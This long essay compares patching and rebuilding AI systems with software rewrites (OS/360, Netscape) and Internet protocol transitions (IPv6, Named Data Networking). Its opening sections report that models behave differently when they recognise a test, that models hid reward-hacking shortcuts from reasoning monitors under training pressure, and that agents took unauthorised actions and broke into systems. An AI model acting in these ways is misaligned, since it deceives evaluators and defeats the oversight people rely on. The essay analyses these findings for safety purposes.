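Anthropic measured test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator examined each transcript from an automated set of tests, using interpretability tools, which help translate a model's internal activity into something people can understand. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. By that standard, awareness affected 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure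 the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The effect on audit results could be modest or very large. Suppose that recognising a test cuts misbehaviour to a fifth, roughly as in peralice's experiment, and that a model recognises the test in 43 per cent of audit transcripts but never mistakes real use for a test. If the true rate of misbehaviour is r, the audit measures 0.57r + 0.43 × 0.2r, or about 0.66r. The true rate is then about one and a half times the measured rate, which a cautious developer can allow for. But a model is unlikely to recognise every kind of test equally often. If it recognised every test for one dangerous behaviour, and always behaved well when it did, the audit would record a rate of zero however the model behaved in real use.

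Internal audits may become more necessary as models change. OpenAI has reported an increase in "metagaming", its name for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. The increase appeared in games and tests of ability as well as in safety tests, and OpenAI warns that models may stop putting such reasoning into words. An audit takes staff time and computing before release but doesn't raise the price of an answer. It only finds problems, so the developer still has to decide how to fix them.

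### When a patch moves the failure

Developers may be tempted to fix a problem by training against whatever revealed it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to search this text for reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a developer could penalise the model for it.

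Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

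If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The penalty would have reduced the shortcuts the model mentioned, which a monitor could catch, only from 89 to 80. The silent ones, which a monitor could not catch, would have risen from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have increased during training anyway.

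OpenAI had already studied the problem in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model, o3-mini, cheating at programming tasks when it read o3-mini's reasoning. When researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, light training produced agents that were both more capable and better behaved. With enough training pressure, however, models learned to hide their intentions. The commentator Mowshowitz explains this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and gives the rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. They can still fix the task or the grader so that the shortcut stops earning a reward, which leaves the model no reason to hide it. This is slower than penalising a few words in the reasoning, because someone has to understand each shortcut first.

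### Fast feedback and failures nobody has seen

Even with such mistakes, there is a strong practical case for hardening. It protects systems that people are using today, and developers soon find out whether a change works. Anthropic tried its newest classifiers on a month of real traffic and could count the refusals. In about a year it reduced its classifiers' computing overhead from nearly 24 per cent to about 1 per cent. OpenAI's sparse networks and LawZero's Predictor have no such traffic to learn from yet.

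Developers can also reuse much of their safety work when they release a new model. Anthropic can keep the rules and examples behind its classifiers, although it has to train a new probe, because a probe reads the internal numbers of one particular model. Safe behavior that exists only in a model's weights is easier to lose. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

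A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if people rely on it more. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026, appeared to be the best aligned it had released, but was also much more capable than its predecessors and used with more autonomy. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but carries out four times as many tasks unsupervised, the number of incidents doubles. Lu and Bengio recount that agents from more than one developer broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic discovered one of its four cases only after an initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

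The deeper objection is that testing gives no limit on failures of a kind that nobody has looked for. Even for failures that the tests can detect, it gives only a statistical limit. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, that limit is 3 in 100,000, so a service that handles a billion conversations a month could still have 30,000 failures a month.

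Even this limit holds only if real conversations resemble the tests. Attackers deliberately write ones that don't, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. More tests of the same kind would reduce 3/n but solve neither problem, just as a better proof doesn't correct a wrong world model. If Bengio is right that the training methods themselves give models unintended goals, developers will have to keep patching the results for as long as they use those methods.

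### Safety cases

A company that has test scores, audits and classifier results still has to decide whether they show that the risk is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers make that decision with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case down into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence might be that it failed a set of exercises. The company would then have to argue that a model that failed the exercises would also fail against a real target.

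An aircraft maker works from a precise specification, can list most of the ways each part may fail, and keeps the design fixed until the next certification. Little of this is true of AI models. Lee and colleagues add that a company may build its product on somebody else's model, which can change without notice. The company's safety argument may then apply only to the old version.

Anthropic published its first safety case about misalignment in 2025. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says the team considered nine routes to serious harm and wrote a couple of pages on why the risk from each was low. Two teams reviewed the result, and both accepted the overall level of risk but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. Anthropic said the work led it to revise its threat models and change its training so that monitors could rely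 more on a model's written reasoning.

By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight main claims, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a model that was good at hiding things could distort the tests behind the others. Two other claims are that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic noticing, and that if it did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

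Multiplying such judgements together can understate the risk. Suppose reviewers see a 2 per cent chance of hidden severe misalignment and think that safeguards fail to stop a typical misaligned model 30 per cent of the time. The product is 0.6 per cent. But a model whose misalignment stayed hidden would already have got past the auditors, so it would probably also be better than a typical misaligned model at getting past monitors. If safeguards failed against such a model 80 per cent of the time, the risk would be 1.6 per cent.

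Writing the argument down does make it easier to see what new evidence should change. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But the company still decides how much weight to give the evidence. A trust can request an outside review of the August report, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised it for not doing so. Mowshowitz also thought it odd that the core threat models left out cyber risks. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low. Mowshowitz also agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher danger threshold for biological weapons, but wanted the company to state what test result would have counted as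 crossing it.

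## Software rewrites: OS/360 and Netscape

Programmers have been choosing between patching a system and starting again since the 1960s, so ordinary software has a much longer record of this choice than AI. Two projects often come up in arguments about rewriting. IBM wrote the operating system OS/360 for a new family of computers, and Netscape rewrote its web browser while losing users to Microsoft. People usually cite both as warnings, although descendants of OS/360 are still in use and Netscape's new code became the basis of Firefox.

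### IBM's second system

In the early 1960s IBM sold eight computers that could not run one another's programs. Boyer writes in *The 360 Revolution*, IBM's own history, that customers who outgrew one of them needed new printers and storage as well as a new computer, and had to have most of their software rewritten. In 1962 IBM decided to replace the whole range with one compatible family, System/360. It intended versions of a single operating system, OS/360, to run on every model.

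IBM expected the software for its System/360 family to cost $30 million to $40 million, but it cost $500 million. Parts of the operating system, OS/360, arrived months late. Over 1,000 programmers worked on it, and IBM still had to create three other operating systems for the smallest machines, according to the Computer History Museum. Boyer adds that one of these stopgaps, DOS (unrelated to Microsoft's later product), became the most widely used operating system in the world.

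Fred Brooks managed OS/360 while IBM was designing it and took the blame for most of its flaws. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) attributed some of them to the second-system effect, the tendency of designers to overload their second system with everything they left out of the first. Designers keep a first system simple because they know how little they know, and they save their other ideas for the next one. Once the first system works, they have the confidence to use those ideas, but they have still seen only one system of the kind, so they can't tell which of its lessons apply more widely. A third system is safer because they then have two to compare. Hardly anyone on OS/360 had worked on two operating systems before.

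Some of the excess came from features few people needed. OS/360 permanently set aside 26 bytes of memory to handle 31 December in leap years, which Brooks thought the computer's operator could have dealt with. IBM wanted OS/360 to run on machines with as little as 32,768 bytes of memory. On those machines, this feature took up less than 0.1 per cent of the memory, but a thousand features of that size would have taken up 79 per cent.

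The designers also perfected techniques that the new system was making obsolete. When a program was too big for a computer's memory, programmers used to divide it into pieces, called overlays, that took turns in the same space. The OS/360 linkage editor, which joined separately compiled pieces of a program, handled overlays better than almost anything before it. But OS/360 normally ran several programs at once and allocated memory as they ran, so programmers had much less need to plan overlays in advance. The editor had also grown so large that it was slower than most of the compilers, though it was meant to save people from recompiling their programs. Brooks thought the debugging tool TESTRAN was also becoming obsolete, because it was excellent for batch jobs but programmers were starting to work with computers interactively.

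As a remedy, Brooks advised designers to decide in advance how many bytes of memory and microseconds each function is worth, and to use those values to judge what to include. He also advised them to get cost estimates from the builders early and often, and to cut the design if the estimates are too high. Project managers, he said, should insist on a senior architect who has already built at least two systems.

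The second-system effect explains why OS/360 was so large but only part of why it was late. Some of the delay came from a mistake Brooks could have made on any system. His ten good architects wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers offered to have his team write them on time, since they would otherwise have had nothing to do, and Brooks accepted. The specifications were still three months late and were much worse, and he estimated that the decision added a year to debugging.

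### Why IBM's customers waited

System/360 was a commercial success despite its software. Customers had installed between 7,000 and 8,000 systems by the end of 1966, and IBM's revenue more than doubled between 1964 and 1970. But IBM came close to disaster. While IBM was still developing the new machines, Honeywell released a computer with a program that translated software written for the IBM 1401, and IBM's sales offices reported losing 196 customers within two months. In the spring of 1966, IBM was in danger of missing its payroll and sold $370 million of stock. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to fix its operating system.

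IBM kept its customers partly by letting them keep using their old programs. Its engineers found that, with a few more circuits and some low-level code, the new machines could imitate the old ones and run existing programs faster than before. To imitate them accurately, the engineers had to copy undocumented behaviour. Brooks reports that the 1401 had 30 "curios", side effects of supposedly invalid instructions, which programmers had come to rely on. IBM had to treat these as part of the machine's definition. The only complete specification was the old computer itself, but engineers could at least run a test program on it and see what happened.

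### Netscape rewrites its browser

Netscape released version 4 of its browser in June 1997 and published most of the source code in March 1998 so that outsiders could help develop it. The resulting project, Mozilla, intended to build version 5 on the old code but abandoned that plan on 26 October 1998. Brendan Eich, one of Mozilla's founders, explained in *development roadmap* (1998) that people who made websites wanted features such as correct support for CSS, a standard for describing how a page looks, and that programmers had struggled to add these to the old code. A new layout engine, later called Gecko, could already display hundreds of leading websites. Mozilla would switch to Gecko and write a new user interface and mail program, but keep most of the modules behind them.

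In April 1999 Netscape still expected to finish the rewrite by the end of the year, according to InternetNews' *Key Leader of Netscape's Open Source Effort Resigns*. The company skipped version 5 and released Netscape 6 on 14 November 2000, about two years after deciding to rewrite and 41 months after version 4.

Earlier in 2000, shortly before the first public test version appeared, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, he argued that programmers think old code is worse than it is because code is harder to read than to write. A function that only displays a window may run to two pages and look like a mess, but many of the odd lines are bug fixes. One might be for computers with very little memory, and another for a user who pulls out a floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took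 weeks of real use to appear, even if the fix was a single line.

A company that throws its code away therefore loses what it learned from its users. For two or three years it also has only the old version to sell and can't respond to what its competitors do. Spolsky saw no reason to expect the new version to be better, since most of the original programmers have usually left and their successors, who have never built such a system, will repeat many of the old mistakes. Brooks had almost the opposite worry, that the designers had already built one system and were full of ideas for the next. A rewrite can suffer from either problem, depending on who is still at the company.

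Spolsky advised cleaning up the old program gradually, by moving code around without changing what it does and rewriting only the parts that are too slow.

### How much the rewrite cost Netscape

Netscape's market share fell sharply, but much of the fall came before the rewrite. The first two figures below are from court findings in the antitrust case against Microsoft, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006). The court relied on Microsoft's own estimates. The other figures are counts of website visitors by the analytics company WebSideStory, reported in InternetNews' *IE Increases Browser Share Lead* (1999) and Redmondmag's *WebSideStory* (2002).

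| Date | Netscape's share | Stage of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 80% | Nearly three years before the decision |
| November 1997 | 55% | Eleven months before the decision |
| August 1999 | 24.7% | Nine months after the decision |
| August 2001 | 13% | Nine months after the release of Netscape 6 |
| August 2002 | 3.4% | Two months after Mozilla 1.0 |

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the decline was clearly under way before October 1998. In the United States, Netscape lost nine points in the first half of that year, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Leading, But Losing Shares in U.S. Browser Market* (1998). Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer. Its executives doubted that this would be enough, and according to the court findings from the U.S. Department of Justice, they set out to restrict Netscape's access to the main channels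 for distributing browsers.

The rewrite may still have turned Netscape's decline into a collapse. *IE 6 Adoption Soars, Netscape Use Plummets* (BetaNews, 2002) reported that Netscape held about 12 per cent of the market for over a year, then dropped to 7 per cent within seven months of the release of Internet Explorer 6. Netscape 6 was available by then, but it wasn't good enough to stop people leaving. Two months before Netscape 6 was released, Eich (2000) wrote in *mozilla development roadmap* that the underlying code still needed "performance, stability, and correctness". Eich later recalled that a few managers insisted on shipping the browser over the staff's objections.

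It's hard to know how Netscape would have done if it had kept the old code. According to List Apart's *Netscape Bites Bullet*, a version 5 built on that code would have shipped much sooner, but with little more support for web standards than version 4. Netscape would have had something to sell in 1999, and website designers would have continued to complain about it. Given Microsoft's advantages, Netscape would probably have kept losing users, but more slowly.

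Rob Landley, an open-source programmer, accepted much of Spolsky's case in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*. He agreed that code contains years of adjustments recorded nowhere else, and that anyone cleaning it up has to preserve them. Linux developers usually turn old code into new in small steps for this reason. But Landley blamed Netscape's fall mainly on its decision to start charging for the browser, which gave Internet Explorer time to win about 30 per cent of the market.

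Landley also argued that open-source projects lose less in a rewrite. Their records often show why somebody added a strange line, the person who added it may still be around to ask, and other people can maintain the old version in the meantime. Some old fixes, such as one for a bug in Windows 95, are no longer worth keeping. These points weaken Spolsky's claim that the knowledge disappears with the code, but only for projects that keep good records, and they don't help a company that needs something to sell next year.

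### From Netscape to Firefox

Mozilla 1.0 came out in June 2002, more than three and a half years after the decision to rewrite. In 2013, Eich wrote that a near-total rewrite is usually a big mistake for a company with a product on the market, and that this one "hurt Netscape but helped Mozilla". He was amazed that managers had chosen it, since, in his view, anyone sane could tell in 1998 that the result would take three or four years to become good. They had cancelled Mariner, a more gradual project to improve the old layout engine.

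The new code also showed some of the second-system effect. Eich complained that Gecko's early developers were too fond of abstraction (general-purpose structure that makes code more flexible but harder to follow) and that Mozilla spent years removing it.

Firefox grew out of a smaller project within Mozilla to make a browser without the mail program and other parts of the suite. AOL, which had bought Netscape, provided $2 million to set up the Mozilla Foundation. In October 2004, shortly before the release of Firefox 1.0, the browser had 3 per cent of the market, according to InternetNews' *Another Slide in IE's Market Share* (2004). Five years later it had roughly 30 per cent.

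Spolsky was right about the delay but wrong that there was no reason to expect the new code to be better. Important web standards were still being settled in 1998, and Gecko's developers could design for them from the start. The benefits came too late for Netscape and AOL, which bore most of the cost of the rewrite. Most of the gain went to a non-profit foundation and the users of Firefox.

### Replacing a system while keeping the old one

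Spolsky also mentions Pyramid, Microsoft's abandoned attempt to rewrite Word for Windows from scratch, which did much less damage. He calls it a financial disaster but not a strategic one, because Microsoft had never stopped working on the old code and still had a product to ship. Netscape went on releasing minor updates to version 4, but coordinated work on its layout code stopped on the day of the decision. A company that keeps both projects going has to pay two teams, but it limits its losses if the new project fails.

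Apple did something similar, successfully, when it replaced the Macintosh operating system. The old Mac OS gave programs little protection from one another, so one faulty program could crash the whole computer. Apple spent years on a successor called Copland and cancelled it in 1996. It then agreed to buy NeXT for about $400 million and built Mac OS X on NeXT's operating system, NeXTSTEP, which had been on sale since 1989. The core of the new system therefore already contained years of the kind of bug fixes that Spolsky worried about losing.

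Apple's first plan would have required other companies to rewrite their programs using NeXT's tools, and the largest of these companies resisted. In 1998 Apple announced Carbon, a set of functions that let them adapt their existing programs instead. Mac OS X could also run most unmodified programs inside a copy of Mac OS 9. The first version, released in March 2001, was slow and incomplete, but users could restart in Mac OS 9 whenever they needed to. Apple did not make Mac OS X the default on new Macs until January 2002.

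Apple and IBM both completely replaced an operating system without asking customers to give up their programs. Apple also avoided writing the core from scratch, which is probably the main reason it succeeded with NeXTSTEP after failing with Copland. Even so, Apple took more than four years after buying NeXT to ship the first release.

### Are famous failures a fair sample?

Spolsky's other examples are two failed products from the software company Borland. Successful rewrites get less attention than failures, and users may not notice them, as when Google replaced its translation software. Suppose 20 out of 100 rewrites fail, and people hear about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes. They would hear of ten failures and four successes, and might conclude that about 70 per cent of rewrites fail. The bias can also go the other way, because companies hide their failures. By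 Spolsky's account, Microsoft kept quiet about its failed Pyramid rewrite.

In 2011 Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, researchers at Oxford, published an analysis of a larger sample, 1,471 IT projects of all kinds. The average project cost 27 per cent more than planned. One in six was what they called a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200 per cent and a schedule overrun of almost 70 per cent. These figures imply that the other five-sixths came in about 8 per cent under budget on average. Most of the risk was in a minority of projects that went very badly wrong, as OS/360 had.

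Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2022 study of 5,392 projects. The overruns followed a power law, which means that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve. The researchers suggested that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part causes problems in others, and they supported the idea with a computer simulation.

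Neither study compares rewrites with gradual improvements, so they can't show that rewrites are riskier. They do give managers good reason to ask whether their company could survive a 200 per cent overrun, since the average overrun is a poor guide to that risk. If the explanation about dependence is right, dividing a project into parts that can fail separately should make the worst outcomes less likely.

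### The strangler pattern

Incremental replacement divides the work in this way and is the usual alternative to a full rewrite. The software developer Martin Fowler named one form of it after the strangler figs of Queensland, which grow around a host tree until it dies and the fig stands alone. In *Original Strangler Fig Application*, Fowler (2004) recommended building a new system around the edges of the old one over several years, until no part of the old one is needed.

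Engineers start by finding or making seams, places where they can replace one piece of the old system without disturbing the rest. They intercept requests at a seam and send some to new code. If the new piece works, they move on to the next; otherwise, they can send the requests back to the old code. *Strangler Applications* (Hammant, 2013) describes replacing a small percentage of a system, putting old and new into service together, and repeating the process.

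Data need more care, because two systems that both change the same records can easily make them inconsistent. Microsoft recommends that engineers first copy the old database into a new one. The new system then writes every change to both databases but still reads from the old one while the engineers check that the two match. Once they match, the new database takes over, and the engineers can retire the old one after validating the new one.

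Fowler (2024) writes in *Strangler Fig* that, in his experience, most attempts to replace a whole system at once have failed. Users won't wait years for new features, and it is often hard to find out exactly what the old system does. Much of what it does is also no longer wanted, so copying everything would be a waste. With gradual replacement, the company benefits from each part as soon as it works. If a project to replace ten parts runs out of money after six, the company has six new parts in use, whereas a full rewrite stopped at the same point has usually delivered nothing.

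Fowler's evidence comes from his own and his colleagues' projects, and the one he praised in 2004 had not yet replaced its old system. Gradual replacement also requires engineers to write temporary code so that the old and new systems can work together, then throw it away at the end. Fowler thinks the lower risk is worth the extra work. A full rewrite now takes less human effort than it did then, because AI agents can do most of the typing, as they did for Bun.

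Old software rarely divides cleanly into parts that can be replaced one at a time, and some faults are in the part that everything else depends on. Mozilla could carry over its JavaScript engine, but its leaders decided that the old layout code was beyond repair. Whether they were right is still debatable, because Netscape cancelled Mariner before anyone could find out. The strangler pattern also assumes that one organisation can direct requests to either the old system or the new one, which is not possible on a network where thousands of independent owners would each have to switch.

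## Clean-slate Internet projects and IPv6

The Internet joins more than 75,000 networks, run independently by phone companies, universities, banks and other organisations, and nobody can order all of them to change. Many researchers in the 2000s still thought the Internet needed a new design, and the American government paid for several. Engineers had already agreed on a much smaller change, a new version of the Internet Protocol called IPv6, and were waiting for people to use it.

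### Why researchers wanted a new Internet

The Internet Protocol (IP) sends data in small packets. Each packet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and destination, and devices called routers forward it from one to the other. IP doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive or check that the sender's address is genuine.

In *Future Internet Architecture*, Rexford and Dovrolis (2010) debated whether researchers should start again or improve the existing Internet. Jennifer Rexford of Princeton, who defended starting again, traced many security problems to the ease of faking an identity. In routing, for example, each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours usually accept the announcement and pass it on. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement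 spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

Mobility is also difficult, because an IP address describes a machine's place in the network. A phone that moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network gets a new address, and connections that depend on the old one break. Addresses were running out too. Version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, so it allows only about 4.3 billion, fewer than one per person.

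IP is hard to change because everything else on the Internet uses it. Web pages, email and video calls all travel in IP packets, and Wi-Fi, optical fibre and mobile networks all carry those packets. With 50 applications and ten kinds of link, designers need only 60 adaptations to IP, instead of the 500 they would need to connect every application directly to every kind of link. But a change to IP can affect all 60. Constantine Dovrolis of Georgia Tech, Rexford's opponent, thought that this central layer has to change very slowly so that people can keep inventing things above and below it.

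According to *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking*, a 2001 report from the U.S. National Academies warned that the Internet was ossifying. New ideas were hard to deploy, engineers had to add awkward fixes to a rigid design, and the need to stay compatible limited the ideas researchers were willing to consider.

### Why nobody wants to switch first

A new protocol is usually worth little to its first user, who has nobody to use it with. Suppose that a network loses 3 units of value by switching and gains 10s units, where s is the share of other networks that have already switched. Its net gain is then 10s − 3.

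| Share that has already switched | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3 |
| 10% | −2 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | +2 |
| 100% | +7 |

Everyone would be 7 units better off if all the networks moved, but nobody gains by moving until 30 per cent have. Across the whole Internet, 30 per cent is more than 22,000 networks, and the operator of each would have to accept a loss or trust the others to follow.

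Designers can lower the threshold from 30 to 10 per cent by reducing the cost of switching from 3 to 1, or by making the new protocol give each user 2 units of benefit even when nobody else has it. If it gives more than 3, there is no threshold. The threshold is also easier to reach in a smaller community. In a group of 250 banks that mainly exchange data with one another, 30 per cent is only 75 banks. Somebody with the power to turn off the old system can also make everyone move, which is why some plans to replace today's AI depend on law.

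### IPv6 and the long life of IPv4

IPv6 changed very little and still ran into this problem. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains in *How We Measure* (2025) that engineers could see by 1990 that IPv4 addresses would run out. The Internet was doubling in size every year, and at that rate the blocks of addresses for medium-sized networks would have lasted only until 1994. Engineers gained about a decade by handing out blocks closer to the size each network needed and by letting machines share addresses.

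For the longer term, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the Internet's technical standards, decided in 1994 to keep IP much as it was but with 128-bit addresses, of which there are about 3.4 × 10^38. It published the first specification of this version, IPv6, in 1995.

An IPv4 packet has no room for IPv6's 128-bit addresses, so a machine that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. Everyone therefore has to run both protocols before anyone can safely turn off IPv4. Huston writes that few people expected this first step to be unfinished 30 years later. Early adopters gain very little from it, since they pay to run two protocols and still need IPv4 addresses to reach everybody else.

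Meanwhile, network address translation (NAT) made the shortage of IPv4 addresses bearable. A home router with one public address gives each device a private one. When a laptop sends a packet, the router replaces the private address with its own, assigns a port number, and records which device that number belongs to. Replies carry the same port number, so the router can send them to the right device. Each address has 65,536 port numbers, so if an Internet provider also uses NAT and allows each household 1,000 ports, about 64 households can share one address.

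In the adoption example, NAT reduces the benefit of leaving IPv4. If sharing addresses solves half the problem, the benefit falls to 5 times the share that has switched, and the threshold rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Any household or provider could install NAT alone and benefit the same day. But APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) points out that modern IPv4 networks depend on layers of translation that are no simpler to manage than the tools for moving to IPv6.

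*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.10 per cent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first majority since the company began measuring in 2008. APNIC, which weights its measurements by each country's number of Internet users, puts IPv6 capability lower, at 42 per cent. The share is 73 per cent in France and 72 per cent in India, but 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt.

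In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, Bush (2026) objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 is only about 10 per cent of traffic at a large Seattle exchange where networks connect. The Seattle figure probably understates IPv6 use, because the biggest video companies support IPv6 and keep copies of their videos inside Internet providers' networks, so much of this traffic never crosses an exchange.

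A reader of APNIC's post calculated that IPv6 adoption has grown by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate, APNIC's measure would reach 100 per cent in about 2043. Growth could be slower, since Google's figure rose only half a point in the nine months after June 2025, from 49.56 per cent.

APNIC argues that this slow progress is not a failure. Companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 equipment had good reason to keep using it. Newcomers such as the Indian mobile operator Jio could save money by building mainly with IPv6, and because Jio had little to switch from, its costs were much lower than an established network's. The scarcity of IPv4 addresses is now another reason to switch. Tom's Hardware reports that since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. IPv6 works well and billions of people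 can use it, but its designers meant it to replace IPv4, and so far most of its users need both.

### Public money for new designs

IPv6 did little to prevent false identities or support moving phones. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, paid for more ambitious work. *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking*, written by researchers whose groups received some of that money, describes the sequence of events.

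| Start | Programme | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 100×100 | Networks to bring 100 megabits a second to 100 million American homes |
| 2006 | GENI | A shared national network on which researchers could test new designs |
| 2007 | Future Internet Design (FIND) | New architectures to try out on GENI |
| 2008 | POMI, at Stanford | An open mobile Internet |
| 2010 | Future Internet Architectures (FIA) | A few larger projects, with prototypes |

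Stanford also had a Clean Slate program, which ended in January 2012. Its researchers considered how they would design a global communications system if they could start again with what they knew by then.

When the NSF announced the FIA awards, its division director Ty Znati said it was no longer clear that incremental changes could meet society's future needs, eWeek reported. The agency chose four projects and offered each up to $8 million over three years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2010). MobilityFirst gave each device a permanent name, separate from its current address, so others could find it as it moved. NEBULA connected cloud data centres through an extremely reliable core network. In the eXpressive Internet Architecture (XIA), a packet's destination could be a machine, a service or a piece of content, and designers could add other kinds later. Named Data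 Networking removed destination addresses.

In May 2014 the NSF gave another $15 million to three of the projects, all except NEBULA, for pilot networks (Dubrow, 2014). None of the four designs has replaced IP.

### Named Data Networking

Most people on the Internet want a particular video or page and don't care which machine sends it. NIST, the American standards agency, estimates on its *Information Centric Networking Program* page that content distribution accounts for more than 90 per cent of Internet traffic. IP can deliver packets only to machines, so software has to turn every request for content into a connection with a particular computer. In 2006 Van Jacobson, an engineer who had helped save the early Internet from congestion, presented an alternative. Crowley, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the architecture that grew out of it.

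Suppose a student wants part of a recorded lecture. Her computer sends out a request, called an Interest, which contains a name such as /university/physics/lecture7/part3 and no address for either machine. Each router that receives the Interest does the following:

1. It checks whether it has a stored copy of the data. If so, it sends the copy back.
2. Otherwise, it checks its list of unanswered Interests. If somebody else has already asked for the same data, it adds the student's request to that entry and sends nothing further.
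3. If the request is new, the router records which direction it came from. It then looks up the beginning of the name in a table and forwards the Interest towards a likely source.

The data return to the student along the recorded path, and the routers may keep copies for later requests. If 1,000 students behind one router ask for the lecture at about the same time, the university sends it once instead of 1,000 times.

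The publisher signs every piece of data together with its name, so the student can accept a copy from any router, as long as she has the publisher's key and a reason to trust it. A student who changes networks partway through a download can ask again for the missing parts by name. A publisher that moves is harder to track, because the routers' tables still point to its old location.

The size of those tables is a serious problem. Routers at the Internet's core now store around a million IPv4 routes, each covering a block of addresses. People have registered more than 350 million domain names, and names aren't grouped by location as addresses are. If each domain needed its own entry, the tables would be hundreds of times larger, so designers need a way to map names to locations.

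Named Data Networking also had to compete with content delivery networks, which were already a partial substitute. These networks keep copies of popular files on servers around the world and direct each user to a nearby server. A video company can hire such a network without asking anyone to change a router. The company has to pay for the service and trust the operator with its traffic, but it gets most of the saving in the lecture example.

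Researchers on ten campuses took part in the project's first phase, from 2010 to 2014, and built a test network. *Deployment Considerations for Information-Centric Networking (ICN)*, by Rahman, Trossen and colleagues (2020), describes several ways to introduce such a system gradually, including running it on top of IP, and summarises trial results.

The project is still active but small. Named Data Networking's *NDN Community Meeting 2026* (2026) lists two days of online talks in May. Participants held their discussions in Ownly, a shared workspace that runs on the new architecture. One talk covered why Ownly doesn't work on another of the community's networks, which the speaker blamed on "a decade of operational gaps in trust and routing". A full session was devoted to scaling routing, so the problem of the tables remains open.

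### OpenFlow and software-defined networking

The most widely used result of these programmes did not replace IP. A router decides where packets should go and then moves them. Manufacturers used to sell the software for both jobs inside one closed box, so network owners who wanted a new feature had to wait for the manufacturer to add it, often for years.

Researchers, many of them at Stanford, separated the job of deciding where packets go from the job of forwarding them. Their OpenFlow interface, published in 2008, lets an outside program give a switch simple rules, such as sending every packet for a certain range of addresses out through port 4. One program can then control all the switches in a network, an approach called software-defined networking. GENI paid to install OpenFlow on university campuses, where a tool called FlowVisor divided the real network so that experiments could run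 alongside everyday traffic.

Meanwhile, cloud companies were building enormous data centres. *How the U.S. National Science Foundation Enabled Software-Defined Networking* says that a typical switch cost them more than $20,000, that each site needed about 10,000, and that they could build their own for about $2,000 each. A company could therefore save around $180 million per site before paying its programmers, nearly four times the maximum the NSF offered across both rounds of FIA awards. The companies valued the control they gained over their networks even more than the savings. Google used OpenFlow to manage traffic between its data centres, and Nicira, a start-up that grew out of an NSF project, sold software that gave each cloud customer a separate virtual network.

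The adoption trap hardly applied to them. Google could replace every switch in its own network and benefit even if no other company did, because it still exchanged ordinary IP packets with the rest of the world. Stanford's researchers had asked how to redesign global communications, but their main success was a better way for each owner to run its own network.

### A new protocol inside an old one

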